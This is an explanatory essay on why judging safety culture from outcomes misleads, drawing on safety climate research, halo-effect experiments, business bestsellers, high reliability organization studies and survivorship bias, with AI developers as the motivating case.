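# Learning Which Safety Cultures Work at AI Developers Without Selecting on Outcomes

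## Why outcomes are a poor guide to safety culture

A company's board chooses which safety practices to pay for, a regulator chooses which ones to require, and an employee may want to know whether the habits at their own workplace are any good. Outcomes are a poor guide to these decisions, yet much of the published advice on safety rests on some version of copying organizations that have avoided accidents or studying those that had a disaster. Researchers have worked out in some detail how this method goes wrong in older industries such as oil, nuclear power and construction. It works especially badly for AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time).

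### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture means the shared beliefs, habits and practices that determine how much attention safety gets in an organization. The term comes from the international inquiry into the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in which a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that every operating nuclear plant needed a "nuclear safety culture" in addition to formal procedures. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at a nuclear plant "the attention warranted by their significance". Researchers still quote this definition, but there is no universally accepted one. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several, the plainest of which is "the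 way we do things around here".

The panel predicted that everyone in the industry would read its description of a good safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that organizations could ask about themselves. In *Safety Culture*, a 2002 review for an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, J. N. Sorensen counted 143 questions and complained that the panel gave little guidance on how to turn the answers into an overall verdict. Sorensen also complained that the panel had "simply assumed" a link between good safety culture and safe operation. Some other feature of well-run plants might contribute as much to safety, or more.

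Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It refers to what staff say, usually in a survey, about how their organization treats safety. Researchers introduced the concept in 1980, according to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, to describe employees' shared sense of how safety ranks against the organization's other goals. In a typical survey, staff rate how much they agree with statements such as "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) used that statement in *Leading and lagging* to survey workers at a manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. Many authors use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them because staff can rate safety highly at a site where practices are poor.

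### Outcome sampling

Outcome sampling means choosing organizations to study based on how things turned out for them. An invented example shows the problem. Of 100 industrial sites, 90 hold a daily safety meeting and 10 do not. Over some period, 10 of the 100 have a serious accident.

| | Accident | No accident | Total | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily meeting | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| No daily meeting | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

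The accident rate is 10% at sites with daily meetings and 10% at sites without them. A researcher who visits only the 90 accident-free sites finds daily meetings at 81 of them and may well recommend the practice, but that high share reflects only how common meetings are across all the sites.

The share of accident-free sites that hold meetings would hardly change even if meetings were harmful. If all 10 accidents had happened at sites with meetings, the accident rate would be 11% at those sites and zero at the others, but 80 of the 90 accident-free sites, or 89%, would hold meetings.

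Visiting only the sites that had accidents is no better. An investigator who finds that nine of the 10 accident sites held routine meetings could argue persuasively that such meetings breed complacency. To learn whether meetings make a difference, the investigator has to compare accident rates at sites that hold them and sites that do not. The management scholar Jerker Denrell has argued that much of what managers learn from other firms is biased because the sample leaves out failures.

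### Retrospective rating

A sample with a fair mix of successes and failures can still mislead if the person judging the practices already knows the outcomes. This is a risk with any retrospective rating, meaning a judgement of an organization's practices that someone makes after the results are in. A team that argues for weeks over a test result looks thorough if the product works and indecisive if it fails. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression, such as known success, influences the rating of particular traits. Phil Rosenzweig built a critique of business bestsellers around it.

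The idea of safety culture itself began as a judgment made after an accident. The IAEA's panel knew that the Chernobyl reactor had exploded when it judged the culture around it. Its first report put most of the blame on the operators' actions. In a revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the panel used new information to shift much of the blame to the reactor's design, though it stood by its general conclusions. It still blamed safety culture, writing in a passage quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture", both at the plant and throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. That diagnosis may well be right, but it is hard to test because it fits two rather different accounts of the same accident. There was also no earlier rating of the plant's safety culture to check it against, since the panel coined the term only after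 the explosion.

A month before a blowout killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, assessors examined safety culture at Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes their findings. They reported deficiencies in safety leadership, but also that workers saw the culture as relatively strong in some respects. After the blowout, the CSB's investigators concluded that too little attention to major hazards had damaged the safety cultures of both Transocean and BP, the well's operator. The later judgement is probably better informed, since the investigators had collected almost a million documents, but it is hard to know how much of it they would have reached without knowing about the explosion.

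### Reverse causation

Accidents change the organizations that have them. In the invented example, suppose the one site without meetings that had an accident starts holding meetings the following week. A researcher who arrives a month later counts 10 accidents among the 91 sites with meetings and none among the 9 sites without. Meetings now appear dangerous because one site adopted them in response to its accident.

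Injuries can also affect how people answer safety surveys. Someone who has just watched a colleague get hurt is likely to give a lower score to the statement that management takes safety seriously, whatever management was doing before. Most studies of safety climate are vulnerable to this bias because they compare a survey with injuries that happened earlier. Payne and colleagues suggest that researchers do this because records of past incidents already exist, while they would have to wait for future ones.

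*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled the results of earlier studies and separated them by whether the survey or the injuries came first. Among groups of workers, rather than individuals, past injuries correlated with later safety climate at −0.29, and climate correlated with later injuries at −0.24. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one measure falls in perfect step as the other rises.) The difference between the two figures is too small to show which relationship is stronger. They are based on ten and eleven sets of results, their margins of error overlap, and an earlier analysis by Clarke, which mixed individuals with groups, found that the second relationship was stronger. Influence probably runs both ways, so a link between a survey and past injuries is weak evidence that good climate prevents injuries.

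### Chance

Serious accidents are rare, so a clean record carries little information. If one imaginary firm has a 1% chance of disaster each year and another has a 5% chance, the safer firm has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the riskier firm has a 60% chance. If an outsider cannot tell the firms apart and learns only that one of them has had ten clean years, they should think it about 60% likely to be the safer one, compared with 50% before. Learning that a firm had at least one disaster in the ten years is more informative, but there would still be about a 20% chance that it was the safer firm.

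Minor injuries are much more common than disasters, but their rate is still a noisy measure of safety. If a firm's true rate is one injury per period, chance alone will give it no injuries in 37% of periods and two or more in 26%, even if its safety never changes. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the most widely used measure of minor injuries in the United States, the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked (roughly 100 full-time workers for a year). Using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, it estimated that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random, and found that at least 100 months of data were needed before past rates predicted future ones reasonably well.

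They also found no association between injury rates and deaths. This is a problem because researchers often use a surrogate outcome, a frequent and measurable event, when the event that matters is too rare to count. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) explain in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* that the nuclear industry relies on lesser events for this reason. Payne and colleagues had to drop the most severe category of incident from their analysis because it had too few cases. Surrogate outcomes work only if the small events and the large ones share causes, and sometimes they do not.

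The Deepwater Horizon is the standard warning against judging safety culture by outcomes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill distinguished occupational safety, which concerns harm to individual workers, from process safety, which concerns the procedures for controlling risk more generally. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP and Transocean measured, rewarded and achieved low injury rates but did not give process safety the same attention. Senior managers from both companies visited the rig hours before the explosion. Hopkins (2011) argues in *Management walk-arounds* that they had the best of intentions but focused on slips, trips and falls and overlooked the hazards that could destroy the rig.

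### Recording practices first

In a prospective design, researchers choose organizations without regard to their results, record what each one does, and then wait and count the outcomes. This avoids sampling on outcomes and rating practices in retrospect. Accidents during the study also cannot influence the records made before them, although accidents from before the study may have.

Safety specialists also distinguish between lagging indicators, which reflect what has already happened, and leading indicators, which give some warning of what is to come. The same measure can be both. Payne and colleagues compared a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites with incidents at each site in the year before and the year after. Staff ratings of housekeeping correlated with the more serious class of environmental incidents at −0.28 for the year before and −0.42 for the year after, so tidier sites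 tended to have fewer spills later. This is suggestive, but the study tested 96 correlations between survey answers and environmental incidents. Seven were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about five.

Blinded scoring is a further protection. Raters judge an organization's practices without knowing its results or, where possible, its identity, since anyone who recognizes a famous company probably knows how it has fared. Beus and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They had four experts judge the quality of 29 safety climate questionnaires without seeing the names of the researchers who had used them.

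Counting accidents may still not show which practices prevent them. A well-funded site may have both tidy floors and new valves, and the valves may be preventing the leaks. Rare events also need to be counted over a long period, but Beus and colleagues found that safety climate surveys predicted injuries less well as that period grew, perhaps because the workplace had changed in the meantime.

Researchers disagree about how well safety culture ratings predict safety outcomes. Morrow and colleagues cite pooled studies in which such ratings account for roughly 5–15% of the variation in accident and injury rates. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports little evidence that the ratings predict safety outcomes. Part of the disagreement may arise because many of the pooled studies were retrospective and counted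 mostly injuries to individual workers.

### Why AI developers are a hard case

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. Even with 100 sites, the invented example had only one accident in its smaller group, and one more or one fewer would have changed that group's accident rate to 20% or zero. A comparison of five or ten whole companies would have very little statistical power, so it would probably miss a real difference between them.

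AI developers also change quickly. If a company rewrites its safety procedures and doubles its staff within a year or two, a description of its practices goes out of date before researchers can count many outcomes. Studying a shorter period gives them even fewer outcomes to count.

The largest difficulty is that all developers have the same record on the outcome that matters most. None has lost control of a powerful model with catastrophic results, so researchers can't use that record to tell careful developers from lucky ones. Anyone comparing developers now has to rely on general impressions of which companies seem competent, or on surrogate outcomes, which may be as poor a guide to catastrophic risk as slips and trips are in other industries. But because no catastrophe has happened, researchers can still record what each developer does before anyone knows how things turned out.

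## Business bestsellers and the halo effect

The best-documented cases of people rating organizations after their results were known come from business research. Three American bestsellers tried to explain why some companies do much better than others and gave much of the credit to leadership and culture. Phil Rosenzweig's *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007) argues that these books mainly recorded how people describe companies that are doing well. If so, descriptions of safety culture at companies famous for being safe or unsafe probably have the same problem.

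### The data behind the bestsellers

For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the McKinsey consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman chose 43 excellent American companies and collected archival material, press accounts and interviews. They identified eight practices that the companies seemed to share, such as "a bias for action" and staying close to the customer. They didn't compare these companies with less successful ones, so their sample had the gap that Denrell warned about.

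Jim Collins and Jerry Porras tried to correct this in *Built to Last* (1994). They pointed out that someone who looks only for what successful companies have in common could conclude that they all have buildings. So they paired each of 18 "visionary" companies with a decent but less outstanding one of about the same age in the same industry, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. Their team read more than 100 books and 3,000 documents, and concluded that the visionary companies had stronger cultures, a clearer core ideology and bolder goals. For *Good to Great* (2001), Collins searched 1,435 large companies and found 11 whose shares had roughly matched the market for 15 years and then beaten it comfortably for another 15. He also paired each of these with a comparison company, and his team went through more than 6,000 articles and interviewed scores of managers.

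Rosenzweig mainly objects that comparison companies do not help if the information about them comes from people who knew which company had succeeded. The journalists knew, and so did the managers who were explaining 15 years of success. Some of the data for *Good to Great* did not have this problem, because turnover among top managers and the size of the board's shareholding are matters of public record and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

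Collecting more articles doesn't remove the halo effect either. Suppose two companies both deserve 5 out of 10 for openness with their staff. Each article's rating has a random error of about 2 points, but journalists also add a point for the company that is winning and take one off for its rival. Averaging four articles per company cuts the random error to about 1 point, and averaging 400 cuts it to 0.1. The winner still comes out about 2 points ahead, so the researcher becomes very confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

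Rosenzweig also checked how the companies did afterwards. Of the 35 "excellent" companies with usable data, 30 became less profitable over the next five years. The business magazine CFO reports that 8 of 17 "visionary" companies beat the stock market in the five years after that study ended. By Rosenzweig's count, 11 of the 17 became less profitable.

These figures undermine recipes for lasting success, but they are weaker evidence of a halo effect. Companies with exceptional results have usually had some luck, so their next results tend to be less exceptional even if their practices are very good. Share prices are a particularly poor test because investors who already thought a company was well run would have paid more for its shares. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was likely but argues that this one was too large and too quick. He may be right, but the profit figures do not show how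 ordinary companies did over the same years, which for the "excellent" group included a deep recession.

Academic researchers often make similar mistakes despite knowing better. *Organizational Performance as a Dependent Variable* attributes this partly to incentives, since one audience rewards researchers for advice on improving performance and another rewards them for rigor. The paper says researchers sometimes respond by warning that their data can't support causal conclusions and then drawing them anyway.

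### Cisco and ABB

In March 2000 the networking equipment maker Cisco Systems was briefly the most valuable company in the world, at $555 billion. The American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect* (2019) recounts that business experts credited its visionary leadership, extraordinary culture and focus on customers. Less than a year later its shares and sales had collapsed, and the same experts blamed an arrogant leader, a dysfunctional culture and neglect of customers.

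ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, had a similar experience. Rosenzweig (2004), in *What do we think happened at ABB?*, followed the company from its creation in 1988 until 2003. Reporters and academics had explained its rise by the leadership of its chief executive, Percy Barnevik, its complex organization and its unusual culture. They later used the same three things to explain its fall. McKinsey Quarterly's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions* gives the descriptions of both companies before and after:

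| | When results were good | After results fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's handling of acquisitions | masterful | haphazard |
| Cisco's treatment of customers | superb | poor |
| ABB's organization | elegant | dysfunctional |
| ABB's culture | risk-taking | chaotic |
| ABB's chief executive | charismatic | arrogant |

Commentators also revised their view of Cisco's past. According to HR Reporter's *Does success breed engaged employees or do engaged staff lead to success?*, a 2003 BusinessWeek article on Cisco's recovery described the company in its boom years as arrogant, forgetful of its customers and bad at managing acquisitions. A researcher studying Cisco's culture in 1999 would therefore find opposite descriptions in articles from 1999 and 2003.

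Rosenzweig argues that neither company had really changed much. This is hard to verify and is itself a judgment made after the event. A crash can also reveal faults that were there all along, in which case the later critics were right. The economist John Kay, in *Book Review*, suggests that Cisco was probably never especially good or bad, and was lucky to be selling its products when demand for them was very high. The press coverage fits all of these accounts. Experiments are more informative because researchers can change the result, or what people believe about it, and keep everything else the same.

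### Thorndike's officer ratings

The psychologist Edward Thorndike identified the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on what he called a constant error in psychological ratings. He studied the marks that military officers gave their men for separate qualities. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the figures for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets. The officer's marks for intelligence correlated with those for character (0.64), leadership (0.58) and physique (0.51).

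Thorndike thought that correlations like these were too high, and too similar to one another, to be real. The correlation with physique is the most suspicious, since there is little reason to expect cleverer cadets to be so much fitter. More likely, the officer formed a general opinion of each cadet and let it influence every mark. Rosenzweig argues that financial results shape opinions of companies in the same way, because they are the one thing everybody knows about a company.

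### Experiments with false results

The best-known experiment on this is in Barry Staw's *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1974, published in a journal in 1975). Staw had 60 students work in small groups on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes. He then picked groups at random to be told that they had done quite well, and told the others that they had not done too well. When the students described their groups, those told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. Staw repeated the exercise with 60 students who only read and heard about a group at work, and what they were told about its performance influenced their ratings in the same way.

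These students had known each other for half an hour and had little besides the verdicts on which to base their descriptions. McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, describes an experiment that he and two colleagues ran to test whether members of groups with a shared history would rely on their own memories instead. The false verdicts had much the same effect on how those members described their groups.

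Many researchers have since run versions of Staw's experiment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005), a master's thesis, combined 43 samples from 28 studies, with 4,013 participants. On average, people who heard that a group or leader had done well gave ratings 0.65 standard deviations higher than people who heard the opposite. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 74% of the people who heard good news gave a rating above the average from those who heard bad news. With no halo effect, this would be 50%. People who had taken part in the work were about as biased as people who had only watched, which suggests that an organization's own staff would not be immune.

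The participants in these studies were all undergraduates in laboratories, and they nearly always rated strangers. Moody looked for studies in real workplaces but found none with the necessary statistics. The average therefore gives only a rough idea of how strongly a disaster would affect an engineer's description of a company where they worked for 20 years. The engineer knows far more about the company than the students knew about their groups, but a disaster is a much stronger signal than an experimenter's remark.

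Better evidence on experts comes from medicine. Since 1985 American researchers had been asking anesthesiologists to review closed malpractice claims and judge whether the care was adequate. The research depended so heavily on these reviewers that the investigators decided to test them for bias, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version identical except for the outcome, so that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They divided the versions at random among 112 practicing anesthesiologists.

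Caplan and colleagues asked specialists to review written cases involving the kind of work they did themselves. Each case had two versions that described the same care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

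*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports experiments in which participants rated the same medical decision or gamble as better thought out when it happened to turn out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. The experiments address a possible defense of the reviewers, that a permanent injury might be a sign that the anesthesiologist did something wrong that the written summary left out.

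Investigators of accidents such as the Deepwater Horizon blowout are in much the same position as the anesthesiologists who read about a permanent injury.

### Vague traits and countable facts

Judgments of qualities such as "commitment to safety" are more vulnerable to the halo effect than counts of events such as work stoppages. Commitment has no agreed unit or threshold, so a rater has to decide which events are signs of it and how much weight each one deserves. Knowing the outcome makes some of these choices feel obvious. A plant manager who stopped work three times in a year over small leaks looks committed if the plant has a clean record, but may look preoccupied with trivia if the plant later exploded for some other reason. "Openness" is just as flexible, since a company where staff argue constantly could be either open or badly divided.

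In the studies that Moody combined, false verdicts moved general evaluations by 0.98 standard deviations and reports of specific behavior by 0.52. Asking about specific behavior therefore reduces the bias a good deal, but the remaining bias is still large, partly because people were reporting the behavior from memory. The verdicts also changed how often people reported behavior that had never occurred, by about 0.50 standard deviations. Staff who know that a decision ended badly could easily misremember whether managers held a review before it, even if a safety survey asks them only that factual question.

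Records made at the time are safer evidence than a company's later reputation. Rosenzweig's example is Kmart, an American retailer that went bankrupt in 2002. Kmart improved during the 1990s by several objective measures, including its management of inventory, purchasing and deliveries, but its rivals Walmart and Target improved faster. Someone who relied on Kmart's reputation in 2002 would probably have concluded that its operations had got worse.

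The facts that are easiest to count may not be the ones that matter, and a person who knows the outcome can still choose which facts to count. Almost any large plant has some overdue maintenance, and investigators are much more likely to look for it after an explosion. To avoid this, a researcher has to choose which facts to count before knowing the results.

### When good traits really do go together

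Psychologists have also argued that Thorndike's interpretation was too hasty. The cleverer cadets may really have had better characters and made better leaders. Kay similarly argues that a hotel with friendly reception staff probably has clean rooms too, because managers who are good at motivating one group of staff are often good at motivating the other. Companies with good safety training may likewise have good maintenance because they are well run.

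Researchers call an association between traits "true halo" if it is real and "illusory halo" if it exists only in the rater's mind. They usually measure halo by how strongly a rater's marks for different traits correlate, or by how little each person's marks vary across traits. Murphy and colleagues argue in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) that such measures mix up the two kinds. They reviewed the research and concluded that every major part of the traditional view of halo was wrong or doubtful, including the beliefs that it is common and harmful. They called for a moratorium on using these measures as outcomes in applied research.

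A simple model shows why the two are so hard to separate. Suppose that a rater's mark for each trait is the true level of the trait, T, plus some multiple h of the rater's general impression, G, plus random error. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the random errors are independent of everything else, the covariance between the marks for traits 1 and 2 is

cov(T₁, T₂) + h² var(G) + h [cov(T₁, G) + cov(T₂, G)].

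The first term is true halo, and the rest appears only if the rater lets the general impression affect the marks (h is above zero). A researcher who has only the marks can't tell from a large total whether the traits really go together, the rater is biased, or both.

Staw's method avoids this by assigning the general impression at random. Groups that hear good news are then no better on average than groups that hear bad news, so any average difference between their ratings is illusory halo. Caplan and colleagues did the same by keeping the care identical and changing the injury.

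In *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect*, Johnson and Vidulich (1956) had 36 people rate five well-known individuals on five traits. Half of the raters judged one person a day on all five traits. The other half judged all five people on one trait a day, which made it harder to carry an impression of a person from one trait to the next. If halo came entirely from real associations between the traits, the order of the ratings should have made no difference. Johnson and Vidulich concluded that halo is partly an error of judgment, though 36 raters is a small sample for that conclusion.

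Ratings with a lot of halo can still be useful. In *Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, a study of retail sales staff, employees filled in a questionnaire measuring three separate traits, and their supervisors rated them about eight weeks later. None of the three traits predicted the supervisors' ratings, but an overall score that combined them did. The study concludes that supervisors mostly give a general impression, which is a useful measure of overall job performance.

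That is reassuring for an employer who wants to know whom to promote. It is less helpful to a board choosing between paying for more training and paying for an anonymous reporting line, because a general impression can't show which one makes the difference. If the impression came from the results, it can't even show that good management matters. An outsider who guesses that a profitable company has a good culture may well be right, but the guess adds no information about the culture beyond what was in the profits. Results can also influence culture. CFO mentions a 2003 University of Maryland study in which financial performance predicted employee satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted performance.

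The experiments measure how much hearing about a result changes people's ratings. To find out whether culture affects results, researchers need either blinded scoring or a prospective design, which follows organizations forward in time. Researchers who use a prospective design also need to check whether the ratings predict accidents any better than the past record does, because raters who visit a plant already know its record. A plant with a clean record may get high marks partly for that reason. If it then stays accident-free because its equipment is new, its high marks will appear to have predicted its safety.

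## High reliability organizations, chosen for their records

Hospitals have taken much of their safety advice from research on high reliability organizations, and some people want AI developers to do the same. Researchers chose these organizations because they worked in hazardous fields and had very few serious failures. The researchers spent a lot of time watching people at work, which is a better method than reading articles by journalists who already know how a company is doing. But the researchers also knew the organizations' records before they arrived. According to *What do we really know about HROs*, a literature search on the subject typically turns up several thousand papers, so the choice of a few sites in the 1980s has had a lot of influence.

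### The original field studies

The research began at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin had become interested in disasters that seemed to have organizational causes, such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. In response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies whose parts interact in complex ways and leave operators little time to react. The Berkeley group wanted to understand some apparent exceptions.

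Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the three original sites as the US Navy's newest class of aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, owned by the California utility PG&E. (An early article by the group lists PG&E's management of its electricity grid instead of the plant.) According to Roberts, the group deliberately selected on outcomes, starting with organizations that had "a disposition to fail" and had not failed, rather than with failures.

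The fullest early account is *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), which follows two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, wet, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. The researchers expected a rigid hierarchy and often saw one, but not during flight operations. Even the most junior person on the deck could halt flying without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if something was wrong. Nobody punished false alarms, and officers often publicly congratulated people who turned out to be right.

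The best example of their method is the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. The crew has to adjust the gear for each aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set each of the four engines that control the cables, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the settings over the radio, mainly for anything that sounds wrong. In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing. That meant about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

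Karl Weick, who joined the project early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others to turn observations like these into general principles. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, trace the list to a paper of 1999, and Weick and Sutcliffe brought it to a wide audience in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). There are five principles:

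- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, not as proof that the system works.
- Reluctance to simplify. Staff distrust easy explanations and convenient labels. Weick and Sutcliffe's example is NASA, where people played down the damage that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia by classing it as a maintenance problem with tiles.
- Sensitivity to operations. People pay attention to what is actually happening on the deck or the ward, and not only to the plan.
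- Commitment to resilience. The organization keeps training and spare resources for recovering from errors that it failed to prevent.
- Deference to expertise. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

### What the successful sites could show

The carriers' record with the arresting gear was not luck. If errors bad enough to lose an aircraft had happened three times per million settings, the Enterprise would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through a million settings without one, so a much higher rate is hard to believe. Experienced crew members thought that the whole fleet had made six or seven such errors in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. This figure is rough because it depends on people's memories, and the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody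 corrected in time.

The carriers were good at landing aircraft, which a crew may do hundreds of times in a day. The record contains much less information about rarer kinds of failure. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that the Enterprise had recently run aground off San Diego, and suggest that an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame. Roberts lists the 2010 explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, among recent failures to operate reliably. Neither accident refutes the research, because the group studied flight operations on the carriers and a nuclear plant at PG&E, and didn't study navigation or gas pipelines. Roberts accepts that such units may not have been representative of the larger organizations. An organization that is excellent at one dangerous task may be ordinary at another, and outsiders tend to credit the whole organization for the excellent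 part.

Explaining the good record is harder, because the group had no sites with the same habits and a bad record, or with different habits and an equally good one. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that their work was far from complete, "particularly with regard to comparisons with other organizations", though they believed they had already identified causes of central importance. Three decades later, Roberts wrote that most research in the field "still selects on the dependent variable", which is another name for outcome sampling.

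Roberts also tells a story, probably invented, about an officer who inspected an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war pointed out that the man was holding the horses. Roberts thinks high reliability organizations probably have obsolete habits too. A researcher who had picked that crew for its accuracy, and had no inaccurate crews to compare it with, could easily have recommended the man's stance to other crews.

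High turnover shows why the lack of comparisons matters. Rochlin and colleagues credit the constant replacement of the carriers' crews with "contributing greatly" to the carriers' effectiveness, because it forces everyone to keep teaching and learning and prevents complacency. They also report that air traffic control and electrical utilities stress long training and stable teams. All these organizations had good records, so high turnover can't be what they had in common. It may help on a ship and do harm in a control tower, or it may be a handicap that the Navy has learned to cope with. If a carrier had lost several aircraft, an investigator would very likely have blamed the turnover, much as business writers changed their view of Cisco's culture when its results changed.

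The group also arrived late. Roberts explains that they concentrated on how the organizations worked at the time because they knew little about past practice. The number of US naval aircraft destroyed in a year fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Some of the drop came from having a smaller fleet, but the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, lenses to guide pilots as they land, and radar control of approaching aircraft. Someone who boarded a carrier in the 1980s saw the culture and the equipment together and could not tell how much each had contributed.

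### Denrell's argument about survivors

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) shows that looking only at successes can make a practice look valuable when it has no benefit. The organizations anyone can observe today are the survivors of a larger group. Some practices make results more variable without improving them on average. Firms that adopt such a practice tend to do very well or very badly, and those that do very badly tend to close. The survivors among them are mostly the lucky ones, so the practice appears to cause success.

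Imagine 200 firms, 100 cautious and 100 risk-taking. Every cautious firm earns 10. Half of the risk-takers earn 30, and the other half lose 10 and close.

| | Firms at the start | Average result, all firms | Firms still open | Average result, firms still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Risk-taking | 100 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Across all 200 firms, risk-taking makes no difference to the average. But an analyst who surveys the 150 firms still in business will find that the risk-takers earn three times as much as the cautious firms. Pairing outstanding companies with mediocre ones, as Collins did for *Good to Great*, would not solve the problem here, because the 50 best survivors all take risks and the other 100 are all cautious.

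The survivors would look the same even if risk-taking were a bad idea. If the unlucky firms lost 50 each instead of 10, the average risk-taker would lose 10, which is 20 worse than the average cautious firm, but the survivors would still earn 30.

According to Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, Denrell came to this idea in a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project costs most when its founder refuses to give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it. When he asked some experts on best practice whether they had studied failures, they replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

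The example is more worrying when applied to safety. Suppose the 200 are industrial sites. Half of them follow every procedure and have a 1% chance of a disaster each year. The other half cut corners, finish their work 20% faster, and have a 5% chance. A disaster closes a site for good. After ten years, about 90 of the careful sites and 60 of the corner-cutters are still open, and all 150 have perfect records. A consultant looking for sites that are both fast and safe would choose the corner-cutters, and might well praise their flexibility. Over the next ten years, about 24 of those 60 sites would have a disaster, compared with about 9 of the 90 careful ones.

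High reliability research seems vulnerable to this mistake at least on rule-breaking, because people who bend the rules at a site that has never had a disaster look like experts. Leveson and colleagues summarize the theory as holding that front-line workers who know the technology may sometimes have to get around "foolish" rules to keep things safe. They reply that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents but have also frequently caused them, and that the information needed to tell the two situations apart is usually available only afterwards.

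In other respects Denrell's argument fits safety less well than business. Bankrupt firms quickly drop out of the data, but investigators may spend years on a disaster, so there is plenty of information about organizations that failed. But that information nearly always dates from after the failure. Researchers rarely have close, friendly, day-to-day observations, like those the Berkeley group made on the carriers, of an organization that later had a catastrophe.

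### The case for close observation

Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value to the Berkeley group at first, because a researcher needs to know the basics of how a place works before writing sensible questions about it, and there was no literature to learn from. Someone who watches a crew set the arresting gear can see how the crew catches errors. The observer doesn't need to study a failed carrier to learn that a dozen listeners will sometimes notice a wrong number.

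Some of their observations also compare crews with more and less practice in the same navy, so they support the value of training much better than the overall accident record does. The Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, and the ship had to finish its training in the middle of a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues report that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher and that the crew was unhappy with its own performance. On a brand-new carrier, the crew could not at first arrange aircraft on the deck efficiently. These are still the impressions of a few observers who knew about the shortened training, and each case concerns only one ship.

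Another defense is that when failures are rare, researchers have few alternatives. In many of these organizations, as the researchers liked to put it, the first error could be the last trial, so nobody can learn by letting things go wrong. If a type of catastrophe happens once in several decades, a researcher who waits for a fair sample of failures may never have results to publish. *What do we really know about HROs* also points out that the first studies did not claim to offer a general prescription, and that this claim came later, as other people applied the findings elsewhere.

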